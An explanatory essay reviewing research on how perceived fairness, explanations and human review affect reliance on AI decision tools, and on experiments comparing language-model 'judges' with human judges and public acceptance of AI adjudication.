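People's use of an AI system is better evidence that they accept it when they know about a good alternative and can choose it without losing time, money or their chance of a favourable decision. An employer could offer applicants a human review that took no longer than the automated one and count how many asked for it. If the human review took six weeks longer, few requests would be only weak evidence that applicants accepted the automated one.

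Even then, the employer would learn only whether people preferred the software, not why. To find out whether perceived fairness was the reason, it would need to change how fair the software seems without changing its speed or accuracy, and see whether more people chose it.

### Overriding advice that seems unfair

The aim is for people to rely on an AI system appropriately in each case, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Someone who follows every recommendation of a very accurate system will do well, but she is not relying on it appropriately, because she would follow its mistakes too.

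Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how perceived fairness relates to reliance. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer. Online recruitment software does a similar task, because it has to identify people's occupations before it can show them suitable jobs.

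An AI system recommended an answer for each biography. The researchers had chosen the biographies so that its mistakes followed stereotypes, such as labelling a female professor a teacher. One group of participants saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". The two sets of highlights came from different models, but all three groups received identical recommendations.

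| Highlighted words | Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 59.5% |
| Relevant to the job | 3.53 | 56.9% |
| Associated with gender | 2.54 | 58.0% |

People who saw gendered words thought the system was much less fair and overrode its recommendations more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas. But they overrode right recommendations as well as wrong ones, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. The AI system was right about eight of the 14 biographies, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%, about the same as the participants.

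The link between perceived fairness and overriding also appeared across individual participants. Those who gave the system the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. This is a correlation, and participants rated fairness after the task, so someone who had rejected many recommendations because they looked wrong might then have called the system unfair.

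The random assignment gives some support to the idea that higher ratings led to fewer overrides. The override rate was 21 percentage points lower at the highest rating than at the lowest, four points below, or about five percentage points lower per rating point. Gendered words lowered the average rating by one point and raised overrides by 4.5 percentage points, close to the increase expected from that pattern. The words might still have affected ratings and overrides separately, for instance by making people doubt the system's competence.

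The participants' reaction was reasonable, because a model that judges people's occupations by their gender follows a worse procedure than one that looks at their work, even if the answers are the same. Their reaction also made the results fairer between groups. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers about 19 percentage points more often than male professors. With gendered words highlighted, the gap was about 10 points. However, this changed who was misclassified and did not reduce the number of mistakes. When the explanations highlighted job-related words, people trusted the system more and the gap grew.

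People can notice that a model is unfair and still follow its advice. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), people predicted whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender directly, but explanations alone did not help when it used the borrower's university and so penalised graduates of women's colleges. In both cases, explanations made people more likely to follow the biased advice.

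This differs from what Schoeffer and colleagues found, perhaps because gender or university was only one of several factors in the loan explanations. Other factors, such as the size of the loan, could have made a biased recommendation look reasonable. Telling people plainly that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women did help with the hidden bias. They then predicted more often that applicants from the disadvantaged group would repay.

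Other attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. The intervention made reliance more appropriate in seven and less appropriate in five, and it had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so professionals might respond differently.

### Warning people about bias

A parole experiment by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, seems more encouraging at first. The researchers asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole. They took the cases from the COMPAS data that ProPublica had investigated and rebalanced them so that race and sex did not predict reoffending.

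Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was against one racial group. The advice and the charts were simulated. By design, the advice was right exactly half the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers measured bias partly by comparing each person's accuracy on Black and White candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 16.7 with AI advice and 11.1 with the charts, while overall accuracy stayed near 60%. They concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

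The problem with this conclusion is that luck tends to produce larger gaps when people make fewer decisions. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with AI advice and 32 with the charts, and the researchers counted the size of each person's gap but ignored its direction. Suppose an unbiased person gets 60% of cases right. If she judges only four Black and four White candidates, she may well get three of one group and two of the other right by luck, which counts as a gap of 25 points. The last column below gives the average gap that chance alone would produce at 60% accuracy.

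| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Measured race gap, in points | Gap expected from chance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 | About 27 |
| AI advice | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 | About 19 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 | About 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and reported that the unequal numbers of decisions did not significantly affect the results. But the measured gaps are weak evidence of any reduction in bias because they are so close to what chance would produce.

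The researchers also found that parole denials became more accurate. The share of denied candidates who had reoffended rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts, which they describe as a large effect (η² = 0.21). The 45% figure is odd, though. Half the candidates had reoffended, so people who were right 60% of the time should have been right about more than half of their denials. Averaging over a handful of denials per person may have distorted this result too.

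People agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts warning about bias and 56.6% with them, which is not a significant difference. The charts also made the system harder to use. The experiment did not measure how fair people thought the AI was, so it can't show whether perceived fairness affects reliance.

### When does more trust help?

If greater perceived fairness makes people follow a system more often, but no more selectively, its effect depends on how good the system is. Suppose a person is right in a share h of cases when she decides alone, the system is right in a share a, and she follows it in a share f of cases without being able to tell when it is right. Her overall accuracy is then

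f × a + (1 − f) × h

If a system is right 90% of the time and its user is right 70%, following it in ten more cases adds two correct decisions. In the parole experiment, people working alone were right about 60% of the time and the advice was right 50% of the time, so following it blindly in ten more cases would have meant one fewer correct decision.

| | The system's advice is better than people's own judgment | The system's advice is worse than people's own judgment |
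|---|---|---|
| **People think the system is fair** | They tend to follow good advice, so their trust helps. | They tend to follow bad advice, so their trust does harm. |
| **People think the system is unfair** | They tend to reject good advice, so more trust would help. | They tend to reject bad advice, so more trust would do harm. |

An organisation can survey perceived fairness to find out which row its staff are in, but it has to test the system's accuracy to find the column. Many systems belong in different columns for different cases. For example, hiring software might judge applicants with ordinary careers better than recruiters do, but judge people returning from long illnesses worse. Making the software seem fairer overall would then improve some decisions and worsen others. The employer would do better to find out where the software fails and tell recruiters to decide those cases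 themselves.

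## What happens when a safeguard makes decisions less accurate?

A safeguard that makes a tool less accurate can still improve decisions overall if it leads enough people to use the tool instead of their own less accurate judgment. If people have to use the tool anyway, the safeguard only makes decisions less accurate, so it has to be justified on other grounds. Most of the evidence is about human involvement, the safeguard that job seekers valued most.

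### Adjusting an algorithm's estimate

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) measured the effects on both use and accuracy in one experiment. The 292 participants, over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They worked from nine facts about each student, such as family socio-economic status and favourite subject, and could earn money for accurate predictions.

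Before each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them the two sources were equally accurate on average, and selected only human estimates within two percentiles of the model's. They randomly assigned 108 participants to submit whatever estimate they received, and let the other 184 change it as much as they liked.

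| | Could not change the estimate | Could change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over another person | 66% | About 73% |
| Average error of the final predictions, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in their predictions, from 0 to 100 | 41 | 48 |

Letting people make changes raised use of the model by 7 percentage points and made people more confident in predictions that were slightly worse. The loss of accuracy was about 3% of the average error and was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04).

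Participants changed 63% of the estimates. They changed 60% of the quarter of estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the rest, and their changes to that quarter were smaller (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake".

This was a hard test of human monitors, though. The participants had the same nine facts as the model and never learned how accurate their predictions were. The largest errors probably concerned students who did surprisingly well or badly for their profile, which nobody could have foreseen from the profile itself. Using the model more could not improve the predictions either, because the alternative was equally accurate. It might help an organisation whose staff predict less accurately than its software.

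### How a reviewer makes a good tool worse

Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer checks all of them. She corrects 3 of the 10 mistakes but also overrides 5 of the 90 right answers, so the final decisions are right in 88 cases. Her review lowered accuracy even though she corrected 30% of the mistakes and overrode less than 6% of the right answers, because there were nine times as many right answers as mistakes.

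In general, if the tool is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes and spoils a share s of its right answers, her review changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × s

The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. If it is right in 99 cases out of 100, she has only one mistake to correct, and overriding two correct decisions would make the results less accurate even if she caught that mistake.

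Bail judges often seem to override good advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial and a judge decides. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would detain. The researchers used the lenient judges' cases to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if each judge had released the same share of people but followed the algorithm's risk scores.

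The judges' overrides raised this misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. These figures depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones, though several methods of doing so gave similar results.

A reviewer can also follow wrong advice. The review is then useless, and although the result is no worse than using the tool alone, it can be much worse than having a person decide alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%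 among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

Reviewers may also change similar cases in different ways. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all. The study measured agreement with the AI, not accuracy, so it can't show which radiologists were right. But if their patients were similar, some radiologists were probably rejecting or accepting too many flags.

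Angelova and colleagues found a likely source of such inconsistency among the weaker judges. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, these judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants. A defendant's chance of release then depended partly on what a stranger had done. Consistency is one of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, so this kind of human involvement makes the procedure less fair in one respect and the decisions less accurate.

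### People and AI together

Many experiments on people working with AI fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

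*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same team, repeats the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

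AI helped people considerably, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This gap looks larger in the 2026 analysis than in 2024, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so it may not have grown. The 2026 estimate of the gap comes from only 54 experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for that analysis, and the researchers' final checks covered 30 papers at each stage.

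Both analyses compare the combination with either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better in the experiment. An organisation may not know in advance which will do better, but it is worth finding out, because the answer largely determines whether human involvement helps. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

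One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human involvement is most likely to reduce accuracy where the AI is clearly better than its reviewers, which may become more common as AI systems improve.

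Medical studies show that AI can improve professionals' decisions, but that professionals may add little to what the AI can do alone. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors gained more from AI in a 2026 trial cited in *AI Consilium* (2026). Their diagnoses improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

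Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI tool that cited medical texts. With the tool, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, but were still no more accurate than the tool alone. The tool ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model well behind today's best, and the doctors would probably have had even less to add to a stronger one.

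### What reviewers know that the tool does not

Evidence for human involvement comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county gave its call workers a tool that scores reports of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, to help them decide which to investigate. A software fault then entered zeros for some facts about families, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers would follow wrong scores in real cases.

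Workers often did not follow scores that were too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

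The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. For the highest-risk cases, the tool recommended an investigation, which workers could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, and still investigated 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis, found a slight tendency to follow the tool too readily when refusing needed approval, though most overrides were appropriate. It also found that the workers' decisions produced much smaller racial and socio-economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

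The workers had information that the faulty score left out. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's correct records. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and someone hired afterwards might rely on the score more.

The wrong scores in this study were ones the tool had miscalculated. The findings therefore show that workers can notice miscalculations, much as a borrower who is refused a loan can recognise a debt that isn't his. They provide less evidence that workers can spot a correctly calculated score that makes a bad prediction.

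The best bail judges also seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. The 10% who beat it said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. So extra information helps only if the reviewer can tell which parts are relevant.

| Reviewers | What they knew that the tool did not | Effect of their changes |
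|---|---|---|
| Participants predicting test results (Sele and Chugunova) | Nothing about the student | Slightly less accurate predictions |
| Bail judges (Angelova and colleagues) | Details of the defendant's life and what happened in court | Worse decisions from 90% of judges, better ones from 10% |
| Hotline workers (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | The call and the correct records | Many miscalculated scores caught |

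Two randomised trials in child protection are also good evidence for adding a tool to human judgment. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that giving workers an algorithm cut child injuries by 29% and improved their scrutiny of other information about the case. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a trial of 4,752 referrals, found fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors were given a risk score. Both trials compared people using a tool with people working alone, so they can't show whether the tool would have done better or worse on its own.

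Requiring a human reviewer does not ensure that the reviewer has useful information or the time to use it. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has criticised such rules for this weakness. An employer could test for it by having reviewers check a sample of applications for which it already knows the correct decisions, then counting the mistakes they fix and the correct decisions they change to wrong ones.

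### Does explanation cost accuracy?

An explanation changes no decision by itself, but a duty to explain could reduce accuracy if it forced organisations to use simpler models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that it often would not, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An interpretable model is one that people can follow from the inputs to the result. The alternative is to keep an opaque model and have a second program explain its decisions, but the second program only approximates the first, so some of its explanations will be wrong. Rudin's case for interpretable models is roughly this:

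1. When data come as meaningful facts in a table, such as ages, debts and past convictions, many different models often predict about equally well.
2. Among so many good models, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand.
3. People who understand a model can find faults in it and in its data, and fixing these may make it more accurate.
4. So organisations should look for an interpretable model before they use an opaque one for serious decisions.

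Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

This argument is strongest for lenders and benefit offices, which mostly hold such facts already. It is weaker for software that reads job applications in the applicants' own words. The most capable systems for that task are large language models, whose calculations nobody can follow step by step, and replacing one with a short list of rules could make decisions much less accurate. A developer who says an interpretable model would be less accurate should be able to prove it by building one and testing both systems on the same cases.

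Explanations can also affect accuracy by changing how reviewers respond to advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that came with explanations, but they warn that the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

The skin-disease experiment suggests how an explanation can make decisions less accurate. The doctors judged whether each source the tool cited supported its answer. In 25 cases, a doctor's initial answer was right, the tool's was wrong, and none of the sources seemed to the doctor to support the tool's answer. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of these. In another 23 cases, at least one source seemed to support the tool's wrong answer, and the doctors kept their own in only eight. The numbers are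 small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. But any rule that requires reasons without checking them runs the risk that a wrong answer will come with a plausible reason.

De-Arteaga and colleagues were also unsure whether an explanation would have helped the hotline workers, who got only a score from the tool. A list of the facts behind the score might have helped them notice the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped looking at the records.

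### When more use makes up for lower accuracy

Suppose staff who decide alone are right 80% of the time. Their employer gives them a tool that is right 90% of the time, but they use it in only 60% of cases. Overall, the share of decisions they get right is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%

The employer then adds a safeguard, such as letting staff adjust the tool's answers. Their adjustments lower its accuracy to 88%, but they now use it in 80% of cases:

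0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 80% = 86.4%

The safeguard has made decisions slightly more accurate overall, even though it has made the tool less accurate. A small further drop in the tool's accuracy would erase that gain. If the adjustments lowered it to 87.5%, overall accuracy would return to 86%, and if they lowered it any further, the employer would make more accurate decisions without the safeguard.

The more a safeguard increases use of a tool, the more accuracy the tool can lose before decisions get worse overall. For a tool that starts 10 points more accurate than people alone, a rise in use from 66% to 73%, as in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, would make up for a loss of only about one point. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people make slight changes raised use from 32% to 76%, which would make up for a loss of nearly six points. The second experiment is closer to this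 example because its participants were choosing between the model and their own judgment.

Like the earlier calculation about trust, this one assumes that staff can't tell when the tool is right. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. A safeguard that caused two trivial mistakes for every dangerous one it prevented might well be worth having, even though it lowered accuracy.

If staff have to use the tool in every case, the safeguard cannot make them use it more. They are right 90% of the time without the safeguard and 88% with it, so it leads to two more wrong decisions in every hundred. The same is true of the call centre if it runs every application through its software and requires recruiters to start from the score. Letting recruiters adjust the score may still be justified, but the company would have to show that their adjustments prevent the worst mistakes, or that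 it owes applicants a human decision even if more decisions are wrong.

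## Would people accept a more accurate AI judge?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people would accept an AI judge they knew was more accurate than a human one. Many probably would in small disputes, especially if both sides had chosen it, because much of the objection to AI judges comes from a belief that they make more mistakes. For some legal questions, that belief may already be out of date. In one recent experiment, an AI model always gave the answer the researchers counted as legally correct, while federal judges gave it about half the time. But lawyers disagree about whether a judge who departs from a rule has made a mistake, so the model's higher score doesn't settle whether it judges better.

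### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The case closely followed a real appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the law required proof that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

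The experiment varied the earlier ruling that participants read and the defendant's attitude. The ruling favoured either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His attitude had no obvious bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 100 times. The shares below follow from the rates and differences they report.

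| Share who upheld the conviction | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling favoured upholding it | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Earlier ruling favoured reversing it | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, though none mentioned sympathy when explaining the decision. The earlier ruling did not clearly influence them. GPT-4o and the students responded to the ruling but not clearly to the defendant's character. Three judges voted to reverse the conviction after writing reasons for upholding it, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

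Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. This seems generous, because the second row of the table shows that GPT-4o upheld the conviction about three times in four even when the earlier ruling pointed towards reversal. Those decisions were not necessarily wrong, since the ruling was persuasive and not binding. GPT-4o also had to work from summaries of the longest documents. Among newer models that could read everything, the decisions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and were unaffected by sympathy, whereas those of Meta's Llama 4 Scout were affected by both. Only 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case, so a few different votes would have changed the judges' figures considerably.

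### A car accident

In a second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018. It uses a more ordinary case than a war-crimes appeal, which few judges ever hear. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scars and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

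Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. The experimenters also varied which of the two states the accident happened in and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic. This made eight versions, and GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

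In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the experimenters counted as correct, compared with 52% of the judges. The judges' figure would be 61% if each version counted equally, because more judges happened to get the versions in which departures from that law were common. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges clearly favoured the more sympathetic person.

The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so they would probably do better in a real court. The result also depends on the model. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, and GPT-4o scored 90%, but GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, so its rulings in a Wyoming court would have been consistent but wrong, perhaps because it always favored the state where both people lived.

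### Error or judgment?

When the judges departed from the law, they tended to do so by not applying the cap. If they had all given the expected answer, 46% would have applied it, but only 31% did. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the Wyoming rule and 17 points under the looser South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of what a court had said her injuries were worth.

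Legal scholars have long disagreed about such decisions. Formalists think judges should apply the law as it stands, so in their view a judge who avoids the damages cap overrules the elected lawmakers who chose it. Legal realists argue that judges also consider morality and policy, and some think they should. On this view, judges who soften a harsh rule prevent outcomes that the public would not tolerate. A formalist would see GPT-5's perfect score as a reason to trust it, while a realist might see the score as a defect.

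But not every departure raises this dispute. Some judges misread the facts, most often by mistaking where the injured woman lived at the time of the accident. Others may have been right, although the experiment marked their answers as wrong. Under the South Dakota standard, judges must weigh several connections, including where the injury happened, and Posner and Saran doubt that this always leads to the shared home state. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the woman's medical treatment were all there.

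The Wyoming rule is a cleaner test because it leaves little room for judgment. Across the four Wyoming versions, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time on average. GPT-5 still did better, but by much less than in the headline figures.

In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap these judges disliked, ruling that it violated the right to a jury trial. Fourteen state supreme courts have now rejected caps of this kind. A judge who follows every rule perfectly will therefore enforce some rules that courts later reject, though the rulings don't show that judges were entitled to avoid the cap while it was still law.

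Another of Posner and Saran's arguments against calling GPT the better judge is that it decided the war-crimes case much as law students did, and few people would want students as judges. This argument is weaker than it seems, because experienced judges may be better at running a trial or assessing a witness, while students are better at applying a precedent to a narrow question.

Human discretion can also be unfair. Two people with identical injuries could receive $250,000 or $750,000 depending on which judge they happened to get, and consistency is one of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure. Most of the judges' opinions also did not mention how the cap affected the woman's damages. If that effect decided the case, the losing side never saw the real reason and could not answer it. Posner made a similar complaint about AI in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago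 Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said that an AI system's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

### How fair does an AI judge seem?

These experiments measured what judges do. The best evidence on what the public thinks of judges is in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), which reports two experiments with people in the United States. All participants read about a man called John who loses a case. In the first experiment, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case.

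Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing. The reasoning was either easy to follow or too complex to describe in simple terms. When the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change | Effect on fairness, first experiment (1,710 people) | Effect on fairness, second experiment (5,086 people) |
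|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The hearing and the clearer reasoning raised ratings of the algorithm about as much as ratings of the human. In the second experiment, their combined effect (0.29 + 0.30) was almost exactly the size of the gap between the human and the algorithm. An AI judge that offered both would therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, but a human judge who offered both would still seem much fairer. This matters most for disputes that a human official now decides without a hearing. If AI made hearings cheap enough to offer in those cases, people might find the new procedure at least as fair as the old one.

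Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap in the second experiment came from different beliefs about the two judges. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, and another 27% came from beliefs about how thoroughly the judge considered the facts. The belief that a human would better understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, while the belief that John would feel he had a chance to put his case accounted for only 2%. More than half of the gap therefore came from doubts about the quality of the AI's work, which could fade as AI systems improve and people see evidence of it.

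Participants rated fairness before they estimated accuracy, so some may have called the algorithm inaccurate because they already disliked it. The four beliefs together also leave about 30% of the gap unexplained. And people thought the algorithm made more mistakes even though the researchers had told everyone that the judge, human or algorithm, was highly accurate. A court might therefore not convince people just by announcing that its AI judge is highly accurate. But the experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a capable chatbot, and beliefs about accuracy may have changed since.

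People may also overestimate how thorough human judges are. *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Feiner's feature for The Verge, describes how Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, used to review complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence.

A more recent survey, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), found a mildly favourable view of using AI to settle a small dispute. In June 2025, 488 people in Germany read about a tenant and a landlord who go to court, where an AI tool settles their dispute without a human judge. Asked whether the benefits of using AI this way outweigh the risks, they gave an average answer of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers called the task "mediation", which can mean anything from a suggestion to a binding decision, so respondents may have imagined the AI having different powers.

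Respondents most often mentioned the risk that the AI would make errors, followed by the lack of a human element. Better evidence of accuracy could ease the first worry but not the second. The benefits they mentioned most were saving time and money, which seem to be the main reasons they liked the idea. Fewer expected more neutral decisions. People who thought AI was fair in general were more favourable, while trust in the German legal system made no clear difference. Respondents were not told how accurate the AI was or asked to choose between it and a human judge.

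### Where AI already helps to decide cases

In most courts that use AI, a human judge still makes the decision. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports on a random-sample survey in which more than 60% of US federal judges had used generative AI in their work, though fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. One federal judge described in the journal Judicature how such tools could help with a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence. Another asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

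Some courts elsewhere have gone further. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe a Dutch pilot in which generative AI helps Rotterdam judges write verdicts in criminal cases. In Brazil, a system called INACIA sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law and gives reasons for each answer. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, says that many courts around the world have adopted their first automated adjudicators. But Metikoš and van Domselaar find that developers have focused far more on helping judges than on replacing them.

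The main safeguard in these courts is the human judge. European law adds a right to a reasoned judgment and some rights to an explanation when a court uses AI. The explanation right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers only fully automated decisions, so it could help someone who lost a civil case before an AI judge, but not someone whose human judge used AI to draft the ruling. The EU's AI Act separately entitles people to a meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in assisting a judge.

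Human review could undo an AI judge's advantage in accuracy, as it did with the bail algorithm. Posner and Saran imagine AI systems deciding low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the decisions. GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time in the car-accident experiment, so reviewers who behaved like the experiment's 61 judges could only have moved its answers away from the expected ones. A formalist would count each change as a new mistake, while a realist might say that the review was working as it should.

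AI may replace human decision-makers first in arbitration, where the parties agree to have someone outside the courts settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for this, and a start-up sells an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) says that Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. In the paper, Arbitrus's makers are promoting their own product, so the claim about performance needs independent testing.

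They also welcome what they call the "permissive" Federal Arbitration Act. Under that law, US courts generally overturn an arbitrator's award only for serious faults such as fraud or clear bias, and usually not for an ordinary legal mistake. A party who loses before an AI arbitrator may therefore have little chance of winning an appeal, so it matters a lot whether both sides really agreed to AI arbitration.

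### Choosing the judge

Two companies of similar size can agree in a contract that an AI system will settle their disputes. If they know how it decides and could have chosen a human arbitrator instead, the loser has little reason to complain that an AI decided the case. The companies may even want a system that strictly applies the rules as written, because its decisions are easier to predict. Their agreement also avoids much of the argument about accuracy, since the companies have already chosen how closely the arbitrator should follow the rules.

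Agreement to use an AI judge is better evidence that both sides think the procedure fair if they agree before any dispute, when neither knows which judge would favour it. After the car accident, both sides could work out what a strict reading of the law would give them. If it led to Kansas law, the driver would want GPT-5 and the injured woman would want a human judge who might avoid the cap, so each would be choosing a result as much as a judge.

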